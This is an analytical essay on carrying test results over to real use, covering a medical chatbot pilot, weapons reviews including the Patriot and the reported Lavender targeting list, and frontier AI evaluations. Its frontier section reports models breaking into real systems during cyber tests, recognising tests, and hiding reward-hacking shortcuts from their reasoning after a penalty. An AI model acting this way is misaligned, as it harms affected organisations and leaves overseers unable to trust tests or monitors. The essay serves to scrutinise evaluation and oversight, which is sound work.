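The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important details, and others failed to pick out the right answer when the model gave it. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted these failures. An official who approved such a chatbot for public use because it identified 95% of conditions would have been relying on a score from a task that the public does not perform.

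The models in that trial are now old, and newer ones do very well on written cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), four general-purpose models working alone gave a matching first diagnosis in 67% to 79% of 150 primary care cases, compared with 57% for physicians. A newer benchmark, RxQA, is closer to Utah's task because its 600 questions are about medication. Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that an AI system scored 58% on the harder questions and primary care doctors scored 48%, even though the doctors could look things up. These results make it more plausible that a current model can identify when a drug is unsuitable, but they don't show that it will get the necessary facts from a patient.

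Conversation still seems to be the weaker point. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) used 120 telehealth encounters, 30 in each of four groups, to test a system that can see, hear and speak. Doctors equalled or beat the system on every aspect of the consultation. It came fairly close on management plans, at 82% to the doctors' 90%, but fell furthest behind on empathy, checking what patients had understood and taking a thorough medical history. A renewal depends heavily on that history. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cautions that most comparisons between AI and doctors use simulated cases and do not establish safety in real care.

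Utah could have a pharmacist telephone 200 patients whose renewals the AI had recommended, read their full medical records and count how often the AI had missed a reason to stop the renewal. If the pharmacist found no such case, the true rate of misses would probably be below 1.5%.

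## Weapons: test accuracy, combat, and the removal of human checks

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets doctors check fewer renewals as the pilot goes on. +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) reports that the Israeli army reduced its checks on a list of people to bomb much faster, about two weeks into the war in Gaza, after testing a single sample. The article relies on six unnamed intelligence officers, and the army denies the report. The procedure premise holds that the checks around a system stay as they were when someone tested it, but if the officers are right, the army removed the checks because of the test result.

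### What a weapons review has to decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any state in the Protocol that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary and its guide to these reviews, takes this to mean the weapon's normal or expected use, as the state foresees it at the time. Reviewers need not consider every possible misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but US policy has required legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

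An accuracy figure helps the reviewer decide whether a weapon can be aimed at a particular military target. A weapon that cannot be aimed this way is unlawful in itself. Suppose half of a rocket's rounds land within 200 metres of the aim point. A reviewer might approve it for use against tanks in open desert but reject it if the army expects to fire it at single buildings in a city. The reviewer also has to ask whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and accuracy has no bearing on either.

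The people who plan and order each attack have other duties. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, since a missile that always lands where its crew aims can still destroy the wrong house. They must also treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt, and call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

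A review covers an expected use, so it can become out of date when the use changes. Software that sorts drone footage for analysts might pass review easily. If officers later treat its output as a list of targets, nobody has reviewed that use, even if the code is the same.

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test both in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A substantial change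 to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires a new senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon may also need this review if operators stop selecting its targets, because it then becomes autonomous.

These rules date from January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update them within 90 days and review them every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that he was worried a hurried revision would compress testing and curtail the judgement of commanders and operators. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the existing rules work, because the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons go through the reviews, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*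 (2026) notes. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the directive because it is not a weapon. CSIS discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. Article 36 is broader because it also covers methods of warfare, but states can still disagree about whether a database that ranks people is such a method.

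### Missiles that could not fly the real route

During the Cold War, American planners wanted to know whether their missiles could destroy Soviet missiles in hardened silos. They expressed accuracy as circular error probable, the radius of a circle within which half the warheads land. Most of the evidence about the accuracy of land-based missiles came from test flights between Vandenberg, in California, and Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war, the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, and nobody could test that route.

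A small error would have mattered a great deal. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is roughly

1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ circular error probable)²),

where the lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. Suppose that distance is 300 metres. If half the warheads land within 200 metres, each has a 79% chance of destroying its silo. If the figure in war turned out to be 300 metres, the chance would fall to 50%. A planner who meant to attack cities could ignore the difference, but one who hoped to disarm the other side could not.

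Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) describes the dispute over whether the test results would hold in war. Critics such as the engineer J. Edward Anderson argued that because gravity varies slightly from place to place, a mistake in the gravity data for the northern route could push every warhead off target in the same direction. If the first warhead missed, a second would probably miss too. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators in 1974 that nobody could know how accurate the missiles would be in a real war. Such doubts also suited people who wanted the Air Force to keep buying bombers.

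The guidance engineers had a good reply. They divided the total miss into contributions from each instrument, from gravity and from re-entry, and used a model to calculate what each would add on another route. Satellites had measured gravity in the north as well. The engineers tested the model on flights to Kwajalein, in the Pacific, and used it to predict the miss over the Arctic. This is a much stronger argument than a resemblance between the two routes, though it can't rule out a source of error that the model leaves out.

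MacKenzie found that people's confidence in accuracy figures depended on how close they were to producing them. Engineers who produced the figures knew their weaknesses, and outsiders committed to other weapons distrusted them. The people in between, who relied on the figures but had no part in producing them, were the most confident. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest in the middle. Most officials who authorise a system on the basis of someone else's test belong to this middle group.

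### How many Scuds the Patriot stopped

The US Army designed the Patriot missile to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. In trials in New Mexico in 1986 and 1987, Patriots intercepted a Lance missile and another Patriot that served as a target. In the Gulf War in early 1991, they faced Scud missiles that Iraq had modified to fly further. These Scuds often broke up on the way down, so the warhead fell among debris on an erratic path that the trials had not reproduced.

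On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at a Patriot factory that the missile had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. *The Golem at Large* (1998), by Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, recounts that when a congressional committee asked in 1992 whether the president had been wrong, Brigadier General Robert Drolet replied that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. By then the Army had claimed success rates of more than 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, and it soon lowered both.

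| What counts as success | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| A Patriot and a Scud crossed paths (Bush's figure, as Drolet explained it) | 41 of 42, or 98% |
| The Patriot destroyed the warhead, made it a dud or knocked it off course (Army, April 1992) | Over 70% in Saudi Arabia, over 40% in Israel |
| The Army was highly confident that the Patriot had destroyed or disabled the warhead | About 25% |
| The strongest evidence supported a destroyed or disabled warhead (General Accounting Office, September 1992) | About 9% |

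The last row is the easiest to misuse. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to say how well the Patriot performed, not that the missile had failed in the other 91% of engagements. Like New York's confirmed gunshots, the 9% includes only cases with good evidence, in this case evidence of success, so the true rate could be higher.

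Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the Patriot's success rate was probably close to zero. He and a colleague, George Lewis, studied television footage of the engagements and found many misses and no clear case of a destroyed warhead. The Patriot's defenders, including its manufacturer, Raytheon, objected that the cameras were too slow. The missiles travelled tens of metres between frames, so an explosion that looked like a miss might have been a hit. This is a sound objection to measuring distance from a single frame, but it does less to explain the Scud warheads that went on to explode on the ground.

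Collins and Pinch point out that people also counted other effects as success. The Patriot reassured civilians and may have helped to keep Israel out of the war, and it could have done both without destroying a warhead. A government might reasonably have bought more Patriots for those reasons. But a country that wants to protect a city from missiles needs to know whether the Patriot destroys warheads, and the 98% figure gave no information about that.

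The Patriot's designers expected crews to move each battery often and run it for only a few hours at a time. By 25 February, the battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored one-tenth with a tiny rounding error, which added up to a third of a second over those hours. According to the General Accounting Office, this shifted the area where the radar searched for an incoming missile by 687 metres. The battery never fired, and a Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Israeli data had revealed the problem two weeks earlier, but the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Tests lasting a few hours were good evidence for runs of that length, but the crews had run the battery for much longer without knowing that it mattered.

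### Ninety per cent of a list

According to +972 Magazine, Lavender is a program that gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. It learns the characteristics of known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as their patterns of communication, and looks for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. Officers set the rating above which a person becomes a potential target. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

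The army had previously used the program only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that it was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining why someone was listed or the intelligence behind the listing. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining identity check was that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each target.

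In some respects this was a better test than others in this report. The staff drew a random sample from the program's own output in the place where the army was using it. They also measured the right kind of quantity, the share of marked people who were marked correctly (the positive predictive value), which New York's gunshot contract did not. The sample was also large enough. If it contained 300 people, the margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points. If 90% of 37,000 listings were correct, about 3,700 would be wrong, and sampling error alone would put that number between about 2,400 and 5,000.

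One weakness of the 90% figure is that it is unclear what the staff counted as correct. The magazine describes the 90% in one passage as the share of people affiliated with Hamas, and in another treats the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. These definitions differ greatly because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. B. said the army sometimes defined an operative so broadly that the program flagged police officers and civil defence workers. Someone who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom this source did not regard as militants. If the staff who checked the sample used a similarly broad definition, they would have marked a civil defence worker as a correct result.

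Reviewers may also have had little to check the program's output against. Human Rights Watch examined a 2023 presentation by an Israeli officer about a tool that it believes is either Lavender or a program built on the same technology. The tool learns from a group of people the army already suspects and a much larger group whose status nobody has confirmed. A reviewer who uses the same surveillance data may agree with the program and be wrong for the same reason.

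The sample check also covered only the names on the list, while a strike depends on who is in a particular house that night. The army located people partly through their phones. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, who was then killed instead. A listing could therefore be correct when it was checked and still lead to the wrong person.

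The threshold also changed. "In a day without targets," B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." Lowering it adds targets whom the program rates as less likely to be militants. The invented figures below show why an average can hide that effect.

| | People marked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the tested threshold | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% |
| Added by lowering it | 10,000 | 6,000 | 60% |
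| Whole list | 30,000 | 24,000 | 80% |

Officers who lower the threshold because they have run out of targets will attack people from the second row. In this example, 40% of those people are wrongly identified, even though the whole list is still 80% correct and someone may still be quoting the original 90%.

Removing the review changed how many mistakes ended in a strike, but it did not affect the 90% figure, which described the program's output before anyone reviewed it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the program lists 1,000 names and 100 are wrong. If analysts who read the underlying intelligence would reject 80 of the wrong names and none of the right ones, 20 wrong names would remain among 920, or about 2%. If the only check is for sex, and ten of the 100 are women, 90 would remain among 990, or about 9%. To decide whether it could do without the review, the army needed to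 know how many mistakes the review was catching, which the sample did not measure. On its own, a finding that one name in ten is wrong is a better argument for keeping the review than for removing it.

B., who defended the change, trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another officer defended it by saying that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept some mistakes. Tired and grieving analysts may well make more errors than a program, and a fair assessment would compare the two on the same names. But the older procedure could handle only a few dozen senior commanders, so the practical alternative to an unreviewed list of thousands was a much shorter list, which had fewer mistakes because it had fewer names.

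The law doesn't set a percentage either. Every commander acts on probabilities, and 90% confidence about a person might satisfy some lawyers. But the duty to verify depends on what is feasible, so it matters whether an officer with a file within reach could have spent ten minutes on it. The score also doesn't cover the other people in the house, and just as many of them would have died if every name on the list had been right. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

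### The Israeli military's denial

In a detailed published response, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using AI to identify militants or to estimate whether someone is one. It says the "system" in question is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It describes information systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in IDF directives.

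The IDF says that members of an organised armed group and people who directly take part in hostilities are lawful targets, and that its policy on this did not change during the war. It says its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, with no blanket approvals. It argues that commanders make this assessment from what they know before the strike, so it should not be judged by the results. The IDF also says that it does not carry out strikes when it expects excessive harm to civilians, and that it examines exceptional incidents.

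In the statement, the IDF also says that it reviews targets before strikes and chooses munitions to suit the building, its surroundings and the people nearby. It says that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them, and that most of the munitions it uses are guided. It says that Hamas places fighters and equipment among civilians and uses them as human shields, while the IDF attacks only military targets and operatives. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The version in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens by calling some of the claims baseless and others a misunderstanding of IDF directives and international law.

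Much of this describes what the directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless* reconciles the accounts this way and suggests that, under the pressure of the war, tools built to help analysts became a means of validating targets. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In the 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a tool that rates people by their similarity to known militants and said the army had used it in 2021.

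The officers' account also has gaps. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, about when the army reportedly approved the lists. Another said the larger lists came into use some weeks later. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

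Elliott cites the pace of the bombing as further evidence of hasty review. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty. That would leave each lawyer about 17 minutes per target, which is short but much longer than 20 seconds. These strikes also came before the reported approval, and some were on sites the army already knew about. Cox, a former military lawyer replying below the article, adds that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that reports from unnamed sources should be treated with great caution.

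The army's own records could largely settle whether analysts examined every name independently. If they did, and the list was 90% correct, they should have rejected about one name in ten. A rejection rate close to zero would support the officers' account.

### When approval becomes routine

Rejection rates also come up in recent work on AI agents that would help commanders plan and allocate forces. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask what such testing could establish. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions about the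 system underlying these practices. One is that a human operator can control the system, which requires that the operator understand it accurately and have the authority and enough time to intervene.

They give the example of software that keeps proposing new tasks for military units as the situation changes. An officer has to check proposals as fast as the software produces them, and so has the least time for each one when the fighting is most intense. A high approval rate is hard to interpret. If officers approve 99 of every 100 proposals, they may be carefully checking a system that is right 99% of the time, or approving nearly everything from one that is right 90% of the time. Earlier experiments that Richard and colleagues cite found that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people slower to recover when it fails. B. described something similar in Gaza, where checks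 shrank after officers saw that Lavender was usually right.

Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. A military could go further in an exercise by planting proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many the officers catch at the speed of a real operation. The result would apply to the officers and the software together, as the procedure premise requires. Richard and colleagues do not assess whether existing methods can show that supervision works, because that would require studies of people that their review did not cover. They inferred most of the difficulties from how agents work, without running tests, and classified programmes may already deal with some of them.

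The same worry about time arose in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports on a September hearing in Washington about AI targeting. American forces used Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) cites press reports blaming outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by late November. The accusations in the press reports do not establish that a test score helped Maven win approval.

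## Frontier AI models: from no danger found to safe to release

The few companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier models) each test their own models and decide when to release them. Much of the testing looks for dangers that have not yet caused a disaster, such as an ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Often the testers find nothing, or they find an ability that the company thinks its safeguards can contain. To release the model on the basis of either result, the company needs the sufficiency premise, that a result this good makes the risk acceptable. A weapons reviewer can start from the use the army expects, but a general-purpose model has no defined set of uses, so the company has to judge what is good enough for uses that nobody has thought of.

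### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, stating what the model is for, what it is not for and how well it performs for different groups of people. Google compares these model cards to nutrition labels. They were meant for people deciding whether a model suited a particular job. These readers might learn from a card, for example, that nobody had tested the model on children.

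The system cards that companies now publish for frontier models are also meant to report the evaluations behind the company's own decision to release the model. They are much longer, too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

By the time outsiders read a system card, the company has usually decided to release the model. The tests may well have informed that decision, but for the public the card serves to justify it. Some cards appear only after release. In 2025 Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote a governance expert who called the report "meager".

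Companies also revise cards after release. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised its GPT-6 Astra card to note that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations. A week later it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Revising a card is better than leaving it out of date, but anyone who quotes a score from one needs to give the date of the version they used. An agent that works all day without supervision is a different use from a chat, so extending the original results to such agents requires new evidence.

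### Thresholds and rule-out claims

A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes High and Critical levels. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can discover unknown vulnerabilities on its own and develop attacks on well-defended real systems.

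When a company reports that a model is below a threshold, it is making a rule-out claim, which has this structure:

1. A model with the dangerous ability would pass a certain test.
2. This model failed the test, although the testers did their best to help it succeed.
3. Therefore this model lacks the dangerous ability.

The logic is sound, and for weak models the steps are easy to support. A model that cannot write a working program will not break into a power station's computers. If a model passes the test, the company can no longer use this argument to show that the model is safe, but it can't conclude that the model is dangerous either, because the test may be easier than the real task. The company then usually argues that safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, will prevent the harm.

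OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains both arguments. OpenAI treats the three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and in these areas it relies on safeguards, which it says "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". For self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, it relies on a rule-out claim, reporting that none of the models reaches High. By calling the safeguards sufficient, OpenAI asserts that the remaining risk is acceptable. Tests can help estimate that risk, but they cannot determine how much is acceptable.

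In September, Anthropic reported in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that these models had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released, so it could not argue that they were too weak to do harm. It also reported "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly even though it was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Developers can also apply thresholds cautiously. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biological and chemical risk, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because the company added safeguards without waiting for a test to show that they were necessary.

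### How Anthropic concluded that research automation was low-risk

Anthropic's assessment of automated research shows how a company draws a conclusion from tests. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of its models taking over so much of AI development that it would speed up beyond anyone's ability to keep it safe. METR (2026), which evaluates what AI models can do by themselves, reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it.

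Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a revised threshold for automated research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company again rated the risk low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Suppose a company has 50 research tasks and considers a model safely below the threshold if it fails at least 20. Once a model completes 49, the company can no longer make that argument and needs harder tasks or another kind of evidence.

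Before Mythos 5.1 was released in September, METR (2026) made what it called a preliminary assessment of the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days of access, during which it ran a few tests of its own, including one of open-ended research. It then drafted a summary for the system card. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved it.

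METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had seen far more information, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it also found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The findings are compatible, since an early warning ought to come well before the danger. A company can therefore be right that the risk is low even if it is wrong about whether it has crossed the threshold meant to measure that risk.

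Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The public gets a one-word rating and has to trust METR's judgement that the rating is reasonable.

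### What 300 trials without a failure can show

For other dangers, a company can count failures directly. Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for help with something harmful, and it refuses every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably open:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

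Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. At a failure rate of 1%, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test is too small to show it.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate left open (95% bound) | Failures in a million similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
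| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These bounds assume that the trials are independent. If the testers sent 30 different requests ten times each, and the model always responded the same way when a request was repeated, they learned about only 30 requests, and the first row applies. The bounds also assume that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 trials with no observed failures.

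The calculation also doesn't cover uses that differ from those tested. The testers may have written all their requests in English, while a user writes in another language or spreads a request over several conversations. People who want to do harm also choose their requests carefully and keep trying. If 1% of disguised requests succeed, someone who tries 100 independent disguises has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

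Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on what a failure does. In a million answers, ten thousand rude ones would be embarrassing, but even one usable set of instructions for making a nerve agent might be catastrophic.

### Why testers may find nothing

Testers can miss a model's abilities by writing poor prompts, withholding useful tools or stopping too soon, whereas millions of users will keep trying for months. AI researchers call drawing out a model's abilities elicitation, and it matters just as much for finding bad behaviour. In a post about its audits, Anthropic acknowledges that one model may seem to fail less often than another partly because the auditors did not find the setup most likely to make it fail.

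Sometimes the right test does not exist when a model is released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, which matters because companies read that reasoning to check for bad behaviour. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because researchers had not yet created the benchmark that measures it.

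A search of old records can miss things too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company later found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but the wider search could still have missed incidents that the first stage was unable to recognise.

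The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, before anyone had discovered the incident, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. The break-in happened in a test, so it does not contradict that observation. But it went unnoticed for about seven months, and a serious incident among ordinary users might also take a long time to discover.

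### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when something suggests it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception. METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 mainly on this issue.

Researchers used to look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that the translations showed this suspicion in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of destructive coding and under 1% in real conversations. None of this suspicion appeared in the written reasoning, so auditors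 cannot remove the problem by discarding transcripts in which the model mentions a test.

The translations may be inaccurate, and a model that suspects a test may still behave normally. But if testers could trust only the trials without suspicion, 26% of 300 clean trials would drop out, leaving 222, and the bound would rise from 1% to about 1.3%. The loss would be small if suspicion arose at random, but serious if models mostly recognised the trials with the most obvious temptations, because those trials provide the evidence about dangerous behaviour.

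A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. In the four break-ins, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. A model that treats a real network as an exercise may be more reckless than usual. This does not fully explain the break-ins. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the network was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

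In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

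We should be as careful about applying this bad score to untested uses as we would be with a good one. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in models for general release, and had asked for an attack. Anthropic argues that the behaviour in the four earlier incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for an attack. That is plausible, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the incidents partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, which gave readers a useful warning about the models, but it had released the models anyway.

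### A number that improved for the wrong reason

In October 2026, Google reported a case in which a measure of bad behaviour improved while the behaviour got worse. Developers train models by rewarding good solutions, but a model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

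Over the course of training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

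| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled and mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, so the fall in mentioned shortcuts can't explain most of the 61% drop. The model may have used fewer such words for each shortcut, or written less about shortcuts it considered but did not take. Someone using the word count to measure the model's honesty would have reported a large improvement.

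Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI said after testing Astra that it needs ways to check a model that do not depend solely on reading its reasoning.

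### METR's October review

METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment, shows why the grounds for a rating can matter more than the rating. A model is misaligned when it acts on aims its developers did not intend. In its summary of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

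In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

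The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted passages, but it did neither. METR says the company's feedback did not change the review's conclusions.

If a model is safe because its aims are good, a more capable version with the same aims may be safe too, but if it is safe only because it could not carry out a harmful plan, each improvement weakens the case. A reader who learns only that METR "agreed that risk was low" might therefore expect the rating to hold for the next model, when METR's reasons suggest the opposite. Anthropic had given a similar warning about an earlier model, Mythos Preview. It had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and although it did not think they posed significant risks at that level of capability, it said the same level of care would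 not be good enough for stronger models.

### Completing a task half the time

METR also publishes the best-known measure of how fast capabilities are growing, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

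The 27 hours is how long the tasks take a person. The model may finish much sooner, and it fails half the tasks of that length. The figure therefore doesn't mean that people can leave a model to work for 27 hours and trust the result, though it is easily read that way. If doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, the model would reach 90% success only on tasks that take a person about 3 hours.

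| Success rate required | Longest suitable task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 90% | 3 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

The real curve may be flatter or steeper, but either way, an employer who needs nearly every task done correctly has to use a horizon well below the published one.

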